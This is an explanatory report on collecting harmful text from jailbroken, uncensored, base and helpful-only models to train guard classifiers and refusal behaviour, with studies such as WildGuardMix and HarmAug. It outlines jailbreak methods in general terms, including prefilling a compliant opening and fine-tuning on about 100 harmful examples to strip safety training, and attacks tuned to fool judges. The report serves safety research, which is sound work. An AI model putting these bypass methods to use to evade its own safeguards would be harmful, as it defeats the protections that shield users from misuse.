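# Using outputs from jailbroken models as training data for AI safety

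## What the practice is and why safety training needs harmful text

Some AI safety researchers bypass a language model's safeguards, collect the harmful text it produces, and train other models on that text to defend against misuse. A filter needs text that resembles dangerous instructions to learn to detect them, and a chatbot needs examples of disguised harmful requests to learn to refuse them. Commercial chatbots are not a good source of either, because their developers have trained them to refuse. Bypassing that training is one way to get the examples.

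### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and teach it to refuse some requests.

The details vary by company. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes two steps. The company first fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case responses that reason about a refusal policy. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is trained towards those that score higher, using both harmless and harmful queries. The harmless queries are included because a model with too much safety training starts to refuse innocent requests that look like bad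 ones. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer safe requests in full, to give only the harmless part of an answer when a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and to refuse outright when no safe answer exists.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt that wraps a harmful request in some framing, such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario, meant to bypass refusal training. Researchers also use the word for interventions that leave the request unchanged and interfere with how the model generates its answer, for instance by supplying the opening. In this report, the source model is the one whose outputs researchers keep, and the trained model is the one they then train. The two may be the same.

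Many services supplement refusal training with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for material on which reasonable policies differ. One version checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so that the service can cut it off. The guard system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) refuses only 0.05% of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of organised attacks nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give.

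Preference training works on the chatbot itself. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one request, one marked preferred and the other rejected. In common versions of the method, each answer gets a score *s* based on how probable the model finds it, and training minimises

−log σ(*s*(preferred) − *s*(rejected)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large while the model favours the rejected answer and shrinks as the preferred one pulls ahead. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful completion, an answer that complies. Without the harmful completion there is nothing to subtract.

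### Why harmful examples are scarce

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a paradox that better safety training leaves less material for the next generation of classifiers, because models produce fewer violations in ordinary use.

In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) gave four standard sets of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, without any attack, and had four automated judges assess the answers. On average, they judged 2.15% of the answers harmful. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 2,000 harmful completions would have to collect about 93,000 answers. The same test gave 4.69% for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.76% for Mistral-7B, so a weakly aligned model still produces many harmful answers.

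Others have dealt with the same problem by using base models. The Qwen Team assembled over 1.19 million samples for its guard model, and because its safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output", it had base models write the unsafe answers. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) also uses a base model, which needed some handwritten unsafe examples in its prompt to reliably produce coherent, policy-violating text.

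Refusals make it hard to collect harmful requests as well as harmful answers. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a safety-trained model will often refuse to write a harmful request, even when the request will only be used to train a filter. Current models still have this problem. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), about a guardrail already in production, describes dividing the writing among GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, partly for variety and partly because any single model refuses too much of the work.

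Existing collections of harmful text are of limited use. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) notes that frontier developers keep their safety training data closed even when they release the model itself. The data that is public tends to be less adversarial. Requests in Anthropic's public safety dataset contain an average of 1.77 jailbreak tactics, compared with 6.26 in the adversarial requests that *WildTeaming at Scale* extracts from logs of real chatbot use. Paying people to write more is slow and expensive, and it exposes them to unpleasant material for long periods. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) lists sparing annotators that exposure as one advantage of synthetic data.

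A guard model's training data must be varied as well as plentiful. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) calls for a wide range of risks, many languages, and contrastive benign prompts, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. The Qwen Team, for example, pairs a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake so that the classifier does not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Even if a jailbroken model supplies the harmful examples, somebody still has to produce the harmless ones.

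### What researchers collect

Jailbreaking can yield new harmful requests, attack prompts or harmful completions. People often call all three "harmful data", which is confusing because they are used for different kinds of training.

A new harmful request is a plain question that a chatbot ought to refuse, written by the source model instead of a person. These requests are mainly used to train guard models that screen user input, since the training data must cover many topics and phrasings. Lee and colleagues jailbroke a small model and had it write 100,000 requests for this purpose. Researchers can also feed such requests back into a source model as seed requests to obtain answers or more requests.

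An attack prompt is a harmful request that has been rewritten to get past refusal training. Developers train guard models to flag attack prompts and assistants to refuse them. They often use the jailbroken model to test these prompts rather than to write them. In the pipeline of *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), an attacking model revises a request over several rounds, a target model replies, and only prompts whose attack score passes a threshold count as successful. The argument for this filter is that blunt requests trigger stock refusals, which teach a model little, while a sophisticated attack forces the teacher model, which supplies the training answers, to identify what is wrong with it.

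Researchers can then discard the harmful answer itself. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* pairs 100 direct requests with jailbroken versions of them, and trains the model to give the jailbroken version the same refusal it already gives the direct one. The dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* is much larger, with 262,000 prompt-response pairs that cover direct harmful requests, attack prompts and harmless look-alikes of each.

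Guard models that screen answers need harmful completions as training data, and preference training needs them as the rejected half of each pair. Chae and colleagues get both halves from one model, using its normal refusal as the preferred answer and its jailbroken reply as the rejected one. Completions need the most checking, because some attacks produce theatrical or broken text that would make poor training data. A model or a person therefore judges whether each output is harmful and belongs in the corpus.

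### From red teaming to data generation

The practice grew out of red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. Two projects from 2022 already included most elements of the practice.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a classifier to flag offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies to half a million questions, or 3.7%. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make the question-writer more provocative, its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so a more effective attack can produce less varied data. The researchers also suggested "blue teaming", or training the chatbot to make its original bad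 replies to such questions less probable, but did not test it.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. At each turn of the conversation, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, which produced a labelled pair. Anthropic used these pairs to train a preference model that scores replies for harmlessness, then used the scores to train chatbots.

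The pairs came from attacks on a 52-billion-parameter model whose only safeguard was a prompt containing examples of good behaviour. Attackers had little refusal training to overcome, so harmful replies were easy to get. Crowdworkers found it harder to get harmful replies from the chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, and the difficulty increased with model size. Repeating the exercise on a well-trained model would require stronger attacks.

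Deliberate jailbreaking for training data appeared the following year. Bhardwaj and Poria (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment*, had ChatGPT write 1,960 harmful questions and 9,536 conversations in which an assistant handled such questions safely. They then jailbroke ChatGPT to rewrite the assistant's side, producing 7,356 harmful counterparts. They trained two versions of Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They trained the first on the safe conversations only. For the second, they used both kinds for the first 200 training steps, with a penalty for assigning high probability to the harmful answers, and then continued on the safe ones.

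Adding harmful conversations to the training data had mixed results. Averaged over three ways of asking 200 dangerous questions, the original Vicuna gave harmful answers 47.7% of the time. Training on safe conversations alone lowered this to 42.1%, but training on both kinds left it at 49.2%, slightly worse than the original. On a multiple-choice test of harmlessness, the model trained on both scored highest, at 0.810, compared with 0.707 for the safe-only version and 0.689 for the original. Bhardwaj and Poria attributed the poor result on the dangerous questions to unstable training. The method pushes the model away from harmful text, and they found that too much of this made the model stop producing text altogether.

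*MART* (2023) made the one-off exercise iterative. One model writes attacks, the target trains on safe responses to them, and the attacker tries again on the improved target. After several rounds, violations had fallen by 84.7% according to an automated scorer and by 53.7% according to human raters, a large enough gap to warrant caution about results based on automated scoring alone. From 2024, researchers studied the reuse of attacks as a topic in its own right. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected attack prompts for reuse, and Lee and colleagues collected requests. In 2025, Chae and colleagues extended the reuse to rejected answers.

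### Who does this, and to which models

A large developer has little need to jailbreak its own model to get harmful text, because it can train a version not to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses such a "helpful-only" model to write harmful requests and answers for its guard models, and to invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The team still has to filter out occasional refusals.

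Academics and smaller companies cannot switch off refusals in someone else's closed model. They can use base models, or uncensored models that others have tuned to rarely refuse, but the quality varies. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* reports that some existing helpful-only models still refuse and that others have picked up broader bad behaviour during fine-tuning. For a group with a modest budget and a specific gap in its data, jailbreaking an ordinary model is an obvious option.

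So far such groups have mostly tried it on small open models. Lee and colleagues jailbroke a model with two billion parameters, and the three that Chae and colleagues attacked have seven or eight billion. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) trains a generator of jailbreak-like requests instead of jailbreaking a model, and it also uses models of eight billion parameters or fewer. Small open models are a sensible choice for a university lab because they are free, run on modest hardware and let researchers alter their internals. But these studies give little evidence about whether a frontier model under attack would supply better training data, or even usable data. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports successful attacks on GPT-4 for 79.9% of the test requests, but the aim there was to measure the attack method. The closest to a test with a frontier source is still Bhardwaj and Poria's work with the ChatGPT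 of 2023, which is several generations behind the systems now on sale.

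## Jailbroken models compared with other sources of harmful text

Jailbreaking is one of several ways to get harmful text, and developers of recent guard models have mostly used other methods. Which method a developer chooses depends largely on what they have access to.

### Jailbroken models

Outsiders can use a jailbreak that works through wording on a closed model, because they only need to send it messages. Attacks that alter a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) require access to its weights (its learned parameters), which developers publish only for open models.

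How often an attack works depends heavily on what protects the source model. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic ran attack prompts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these prompts, 86% succeeded when the model had only refusal training, and fewer than 5% succeeded when guard models also screened the input and output. The 86% figure overstates the attacks' success rate, because Anthropic had already discarded prompts that failed on a model without refusal training.

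Attacking a guarded model by hand takes a lot of time and money. In a bug bounty run by Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and the company paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Jailbroken answers also tend to be less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. The jailbreak tax, or the share of normal accuracy lost, was 34% for the first attack and 56% for the second. Both attacks broke up the request and disguised the answer, and a less elaborate attack might reduce accuracy less.

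Rewording a harmful question to get it past safeguards can also change its meaning. Anthropic replayed a sample of the bounty prompts on a helpful-only model, and only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed answer. The figure for the safety-trained model was 14%, so refusals explain little of the failure. Anthropic's explanation is that participants had changed the meaning of the questions. If researchers kept every answer to such prompts, they would add a lot of harmless text labelled as harmful to their corpus.

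Still, a deployed guard model has to recognise disguised and degraded text, and jailbreaks are a direct source of it. Anthropic tested its newer detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work it had kept out of the training data, which implies that it trained on exchanges from other attackers. Real attacks therefore seem useful even to a developer that can generate harmful text on demand.

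### Base models

Anyone with the weights can use a base model. This mainly takes computing time and the work of writing prompts that get the model to answer questions reliably.

The Qwen Team used base models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Base, to write unsafe answers. It generated the requests separately by dividing its safety policy into narrow categories, collecting seed requests for each, and having language models write more, often around a specified keyword to vary the vocabulary.

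Answers make up 59% of the team's samples. Besides the base models' output, these answers include human writing, replies from ordinary assistants, and text from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The team included reasoning models because a guard model may have to screen the reasoning they write out before an answer. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the team machine-translated the material into 15 more languages.

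*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives no figure for how many of the base models' answers were unsafe, so their yield is hard to compare with that of a jailbreak. The choice of base models is still informative, because the Qwen Team had full control of its own models and found base models good enough.

### Uncensored models

An uncensored model is the easiest substitute for a jailbroken one, since a researcher can download it and ask for harmful text directly.

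In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wanted a guard model that could recognise the same danger in different settings, such as a chat or a record of an AI agent using software tools. To avoid refusals, they used an uncensored version of GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, to recast 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations and agent records. The model generated 6,986 of the 8,482 samples in the finished dataset.

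Training on this data raised a small guard model's F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, from 9.8 to 66.4 out of 100 on one benchmark of agent records. Pham and colleagues did not try a different generator, so the improvement may come more from the new formats than from the uncensored model. They also warn that the generated records may reproduce the generator's biases and simplify what real agents do.

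Some developers use uncensored models only to fill gaps in their training data. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), two uncensored Qwen models wrote 5,300 of the 464,092 training examples, or 1.1%. The developers chose each example's label before generating the text, then ran an automatic check that rejected empty outputs, refusals and text that did not fit the label. Checking for refusals is sensible because some uncensored models still refuse.

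In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report what share of the answers they generated were harmful, a figure few papers give. They had an uncensored model with seven billion parameters write questions in ten harmful categories, kept 50 questions per category, and collected five answers to each. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers harmful, or 54%. Two human annotators checked 400 of those and agreed that all were harmful.

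That is far above the 2.15% that Chae and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without an attack, though the two studies used different questions and judges. The yield also varied by category. Each category started with 250 answers, but the final dataset has 225 entries for self-harm instructions and only 46 for threatening harassment. Some of that difference may come from the classifier being stricter about one category than another. Anyone who needs a balanced corpus would still have to generate much more text in some categories than in others.

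### Models fine-tuned to comply

A researcher who has the weights of an ordinary assistant can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. This requires some harmful text to start with, but very few examples are needed. *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which about 100 were enough to undo a model's safety training.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in this way and had it answer 1,171 harmful requests from public datasets, while GPT-4 wrote safe answers to the same requests. They checked both sets of answers by hand and kept 628 requests, or 54%. Because the check also covered GPT-4's answers, the 54% does not measure the fine-tuned model's yield alone.

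Fine-tuning leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so the answer is more likely to stay on topic than one obtained with a prompt that elaborately disguises the request. But in the pairs from Huang and colleagues, harmful answers to requests about illegal activity averaged 206.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), while safe ones averaged 21.4. A classifier trained on such pairs could score well by labelling long answers as harmful. Pairing jailbroken answers with short refusals would create the same problem.

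### Helpful-only models and Anthropic's classifiers

A helpful-only model is probably the best source of detailed harmful text, but normally only its developer can use it. When Anthropic scores jailbreaks, it uses answers from its own helpful-only models as the standard for a complete answer.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic began with a list of forbidden and allowed content, which it calls a constitution. The chemical-weapons version, for example, forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry. A helpful-only model wrote requests across the listed categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Anthropic varied the results through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreak techniques. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data.

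Anthropic does not identify the model that wrote this training data, and it withholds some details of the method for security reasons. It does name a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but as the model used to check that test requests were still for the same information after being disguised.

Including text from the allowed side of the list made the classifiers more than 40% more robust, even though the training data already contained a general pool of harmless text. A helpful-only model can write text for both sides of the list to the same specification.

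The version that Anthropic put through the bug bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for deployment. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate but raised the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, generates synthetic data the same way. A simple detector reads the chatbot's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate guard model. This takes about one-fortieth as much compute as an earlier design in the same paper, which sends all traffic to one large guard model. In about 198,000 attempts to get past the system, participants found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that worked on more than five of the eight test questions.

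These results are good evidence that a guard model can perform well when a language model wrote most of its harmful examples. They are weaker evidence for the benefit of using a helpful-only model as the source, because the detectors also improved and Anthropic did not train a matching version on text from jailbroken models.

### Commercial models with their filters on

Some projects need only short harmful requests, and an ordinary commercial model will often write those without any attack.

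Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish safety classifier and found that most of their data consisted of statements, such as hateful comments, while people attacking a chatbot tend to give it orders. They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, with the standard filters on, to write short requests phrased as commands.

This produced 340 requests about crime and 272 about sexual content, after the team removed 12 refusals. For self-harm, only 14 of 200 attempts got past the filter, so the team wrote a program that generated 200 requests by combining verbs, targets, actions and contexts. Górski and colleagues state that they did not jailbreak the model.

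The method is cheap and needs only a paid account, but the provider's filter limits which topics are available. Templates can supply text on the missing topics, though it will be more repetitive than freely written text. The project never asked the model to answer the requests, and refusal training would be a much bigger obstacle to that.

### Human writers and user logs

People can write harmful examples in any language or style and can draw on experience that a model lacks, but this takes more labour. The Polish corpus that Górski and colleagues used as one of their sources contains 6,885 texts, and volunteers supplied more than 60,000 annotations for it. Using machine-written text does not eliminate this labour. Annotation for the study by Chu and colleagues took two doctoral researchers more than 300 person-hours, even though a model had written the harmful material.

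User logs are the most realistic source, but usually only the chatbot's provider has the full record. Harmful conversations can also be scarce. At the rate Anthropic's 2026 system flags traffic, a provider would have to screen about two million queries to collect 1,000 flagged ones, some of them false alarms. That figure covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and collecting examples of more common harms would take fewer queries.

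Logs are more immediately useful for showing how people write when they mean no harm. Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to set the threshold at which its classifiers block a request. It measured unnecessary refusals on 5,000 of its own users' conversations. However, it paid contractors for the harmless examples in its training data instead of using customers' chats.

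### Does machine-written text resemble real harmful text?

All these sources except human writing and logs depend on the assumption that machine-written harmful text is a fair substitute for real harmful text. In a small check in their March 2026 paper, Chu and colleagues had uncensored models rewrite 200 posts from the online forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation classifier had marked as harmful. The classifier still marked 184 of the rewrites as harmful.

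Chu and colleagues then gave the 184 originals and their rewrites to nine chatbots, along with nine ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising the text. For each post, they counted how many tasks led to a harmful response. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with real posts and 3.20 with rewrites, and the largest gap for any chatbot was about 0.1. They concluded that there was no significant difference and that synthetic data was suitable for their experiments.

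The check supports little beyond that narrow use. All the posts came from one forum, and each rewrite keeps the subject and most of the meaning of a real post, whereas a model wrote the answers in the main dataset from scratch. Discarding the 16 rewrites that no longer counted as harmful also made the two sets more alike. Most importantly, nobody trained a model on the text. Two passages can get the same response from a chatbot but differ in vocabulary or style, and a classifier trained on one kind could rely on those differences and miss the other kind.

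### When a jailbreak is worth using

The table sets out the practical differences. The yields come from different tests, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect.

| Source | Access needed | Main cost | Reported yield | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken model | Messages, or weights for internal attacks | Finding an attack that works | 86% with refusal training alone and under 5% with guard models, using pre-screened prompts | Resembles real attacks, but often inaccurate or off the question |
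| Base model | Weights | Computing and careful prompting | No figure from the Qwen Team | No learned refusals, but may not answer the question |
| Uncensored model | A download | Computing and checking | 54% (Chu and colleagues) | Direct answers, uneven across topics |
| Model fine-tuned to comply | Weights and about 100 harmful examples | A short training run and checking | 54% of requests kept, after checks on safe answers too (Huang and colleagues) | Direct answers, much longer than the safe ones |
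| Helpful-only model | Usually the developer's own staff | Training a separate model | No published figure, with occasional refusals | Detailed, and available for harmless examples too |
| Commercial model with filters on | A paid account | Small fees | 12 refusals beside 272 usable sexual requests, but 14 successes in 200 for self-harm (Górski and colleagues) | Short requests, with gaps where the filter intervenes |
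| Human writers | Recruits or volunteers | Wages, time and exposure to unpleasant material | Depends on the task | Natural and varied, but limited in quantity |
| User logs | The provider's records or a public collection | Searching and protecting privacy | Very low for rare harms | Realistic |

A jailbreak is the only practical option when the text has to come from a particular closed model and the researcher does not work for its developer. For example, someone building an independent guard for a commercial chatbot may need to see what that chatbot writes when an attack succeeds, which an uncensored model from another company cannot show. However, the chatbot's provider may forbid training on its outputs.

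The case for jailbreaking a closed model is weaker when researchers want it for its superior knowledge. A strong model that loses half its accuracy when jailbroken may write no better than a weaker open model that answers without a jailbreak. Researchers would have to compare the two on the subject they care about before assuming that the closed model is worth the extra effort.

Preference training is another reason to jailbreak a model, even when its weights are available. Chae and colleagues, for example, take both responses in each preference pair from the model being trained. Jailbreaking that model through the prompt leaves its weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning it to comply would change them, and its responses might then no longer resemble the original model's.

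For most other purposes, jailbreaking is convenient but not necessary. It makes sense for a team that already has a working attack and needs a few hundred examples, but a team without one would usually do better to try an uncensored or base model first. An uncensored model that writes Polish well could probably have produced even the self-harm requests that Azure blocked.

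## Labelling the outputs and training guard models on them

A jailbroken model returns refusals, evasions and nonsense along with harmful answers, so someone has to sort its outputs before a guard model can learn to tell them apart.

### From seed request to training row

In a typical case, a researcher who wants a guard model to recognise help with fraud might start with a seed request for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. The researcher turns this into an attack prompt, sends it to the source model, and stores the answer with the seed request, the attack prompt, the harm category and the source model's name.

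A judge then compares the answer with the seed request, because the answer's offensiveness alone doesn't show whether it would help a fraudster. An effective fraudulent email can be perfectly polite. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, notes that early jailbreak studies often counted an answer as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase. That test would have counted a harmless lecture on bank security as a successful jailbreak.

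Most judges today are either language models given grading instructions or classifiers trained to grade. A language model may refuse to grade harmful text, so Mu ran five of the six judges in the comparison on an uncensored model.

Next, the researcher removes duplicates. A source model that answers similar requests hundreds of times will produce many near copies, which add little to the corpus. A common way to find them is to split each text into short overlapping fragments, then divide the number of fragments two texts share by the total number of distinct fragments across both. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used a fast approximation of this measure on machine-written requests, with a threshold of 0.5.

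Copies shared between the training and test data are more serious, because a classifier can score well on them by memorizing them. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) therefore deleted the training copy of any request that appeared in both.

People then check a sample of the labels. They correct only the errors in that sample, but the error rate they find is an estimate for the rest.

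Finally, the record becomes a training row. In Rao and colleagues' format, the input is a request and its answer, and the classifier must output whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal and whether the answer is harmful. The correct outputs for the fraud email are yes, no and yes. The row should contain the attack prompt instead of the seed request, since a deployed guard model receives the prompt as the user typed it.

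One record can supply several training examples. Pairing the same attack prompt with a refusal gives an example of a harmful request with a safe answer. Leaving the answer blank trains the classifier to judge a request before the chatbot has replied.

### How the attack's success rate affects the labels

The same judge can produce a corpus with few mislabelled answers from one attack and a corpus with many from another. In this invented example, the judge labels 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones as harmful. The researcher makes 10,000 attempts and keeps every answer the judge labels harmful.

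| Attack's success rate | Harmful answers kept | Harmless answers kept | Total kept | Share wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,400 | 400 | 5,800 | 7% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 1,160 | 84% |

At a 60% success rate, 6,000 answers are harmful and only 4,000 harmless ones could be mislabelled as harmful. At 10%, harmless answers outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces as many wrong "harmful" labels as correct ones. The last row is close to what Chae and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without an attack.

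In general, if *p* is the attack's success rate, *r* the share of harmful answers the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless answers it wrongly passes, the proportion of kept answers that are truly harmful is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This proportion is called precision, and *r* is called recall. When attacks seldom succeed, reducing *f* improves precision much more than raising *r* does. If 10% of attacks succeed, halving *f* to 5% would reduce the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong from a half to a third. Raising *r* to 100% while *f* stayed at 10% would reduce it only to 47%.

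Real judges show the same problem. One of Mu's test sets has 330 answers in which GPT-4o mini did not openly refuse, and people considered only 73 of them successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with people on 85.5% of the answers, but its precision was only 64.7%. It labelled 85 answers successful jailbreaks, and people disagreed with about 30 of those labels.

The best judge in the comparison, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer against each. It wrongly passed only 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks, but about one in eight of the answers it passed were failed jailbreaks. A judge of this kind would be worth some extra computing for a corpus of harmful completions.

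*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a much larger audit, found worse results. People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models. An automated judge had already marked all of these answers as harmful, but the people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) They used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which included partial help and instructions that would not work.

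Some attacks make this worse by searching for answers that the judge will pass. One method in the audit tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and selects the output that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In an extreme case, Lee and colleagues trained a model to write attacks that would score highly with older toxicity classifiers. The attacks scored 0.84 out of 1 with the classifiers used in training and 0.00 with Llama-Guard-3, a stronger guard model from Meta. Researchers who use one judge to find attacks should therefore use a different one to label the results.

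Other judges miss too many harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, while three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65%. A researcher who relies on a judge with low recall will discard successful attacks, which may be hard to replace. If the researcher reuses the rejected answers in the harmless half of the corpus, that half will also contain harmful answers.

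### WildGuardMix: labelling a large corpus

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind *WILDGUARD*, is a well-documented example of large-scale labelling. It contains about 92,000 examples in 13 risk categories. Rao and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, built it to train a single guard model to detect harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

They first listed narrow topics within each category and had GPT-4 write harmful requests about them. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests that looked dangerous or touched on sensitive subjects. They then turned both kinds into attack prompts with the method from *WildTeaming at Scale*, combining two to seven tactics found in real chatbot logs. Disguising the harmless requests too prevents a classifier from treating every elaborate prompt as an attack.

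The team collected both a refusal and a compliant answer for each request by sending the requests to eight models with an added instruction to refuse or comply. Five were ordinary assistants, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three were uncensored models from the Dolphin series. The corpus therefore mixes text from mildly jailbroken models with text from models that needed no jailbreak.

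Training on these matched pairs makes a classifier use the answer, because the same request appears with both a refusal and a compliant answer. If harmful requests always came with harmful answers, the classifier could label the answer from the request alone.

Models did not always follow the added instruction, so GPT-4 labelled every example for the three tasks, and the team moved examples whose labels did not match their intended category. To check GPT-4's labels, the team collected human labels for 500 examples. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of examples for harmful requests, 82% for harmful answers and 95% for refusals.

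The lowest of these figures matters most for a corpus of harmful completions. GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong on 18% of answers, though, because people also disagree about harm. When three people labelled each example in a separate test set, their agreement was 0.55 for harmful requests, 0.50 for harmful answers and 0.72 for refusals, measured by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators recognise refusals fairly easily, but deciding what counts as harmful depends more on their own judgement.

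The team also used a classifier's mistakes to improve the data. An early version of the classifier often mislabelled answers that complied but included a warning or caveat, or that did some of the requested tasks and refused others. The team had GPT-4 write more answers like these and added 1,167 complex refusals and 1,167 complex compliant answers to the training set.

The full training set has 86,759 examples. Rao and colleagues used it to fine-tune a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, then repeated the training with one part of the data removed at a time. Without the machine-written attack prompts, F1 for detecting harm in disguised requests fell from 85.5 to 77.1 out of 100. Without requests from real chat logs, F1 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' requests, fell from 70.8 to 60.5. Replacing Mistral with five other models changed the results much less, so the choice of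 data mattered more than the base model.

The finished classifier, used as a filter around a chatbot called Tulu-2, reduced the success rate of attacks from 79.8% to 2.4% while blocking only 0.4% of harmless requests. This was a relatively easy test, though, because the test attacks came from the same method as many of the training attacks.

More recent projects label data with several models and send the disagreements to people. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku to label 32,460 conversations. The three models agreed on both the safety label and the exact categories in 20,133 cases, or 62%, and people decided the rest. This directs human effort to the difficult cases, but nobody checks for mistakes that all three models make.

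### HarmAug: training a classifier on a jailbroken model's requests

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether requests from a jailbroken model improve a guard model, using a method they developed called HarmAug. They wanted a classifier small enough to run on a phone, and planned to train it by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a large one (the teacher). They started with the WildGuardMix dataset, but thought its harmful requests were too similar to one another for a small model, which might learn the examples too closely and miss new ones.

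Lee and colleagues generated harmful requests with Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small assistant from Google. They showed it some existing harmful requests, asked for a new one, and supplied the first words of a compliant reply for it to continue. In a test of 10,000 attempts, 96.81% produced something other than a refusal, compared with 13.02% without the supplied words.

The 96.81% does not measure how many outputs were harmful, because the test only looked for refusal phrases. Llama-Guard-3 gave a harmfulness score of just 0.002 to one of the printed examples, a request for a story about the ethics of lifelike digital avatars. A jailbroken model can comply and still write something useless as a harmful example, so the outputs still need labelling.

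The full method generated 100,000 requests, which went through three further steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a refusal to each request, and a Llama-2 model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples wrote a harmful answer.
2. Each request went into the dataset three times: with the refusal, with the harmful answer and with a blank answer.
3. Llama-Guard-3, the teacher, scored all three versions. A score above 0.5 meant a harmful label.

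The student was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 435 million parameters. It trained on the new examples together with WildGuardMix.

For each example, let *p* be the teacher's probability that it is harmful, *q* the student's probability, and *c* the label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training minimises the average of

(1 − λ) · KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + λ · BCE(*c*, *q*).

The first term measures how far the student is from the teacher. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). It is zero when the two probabilities match.

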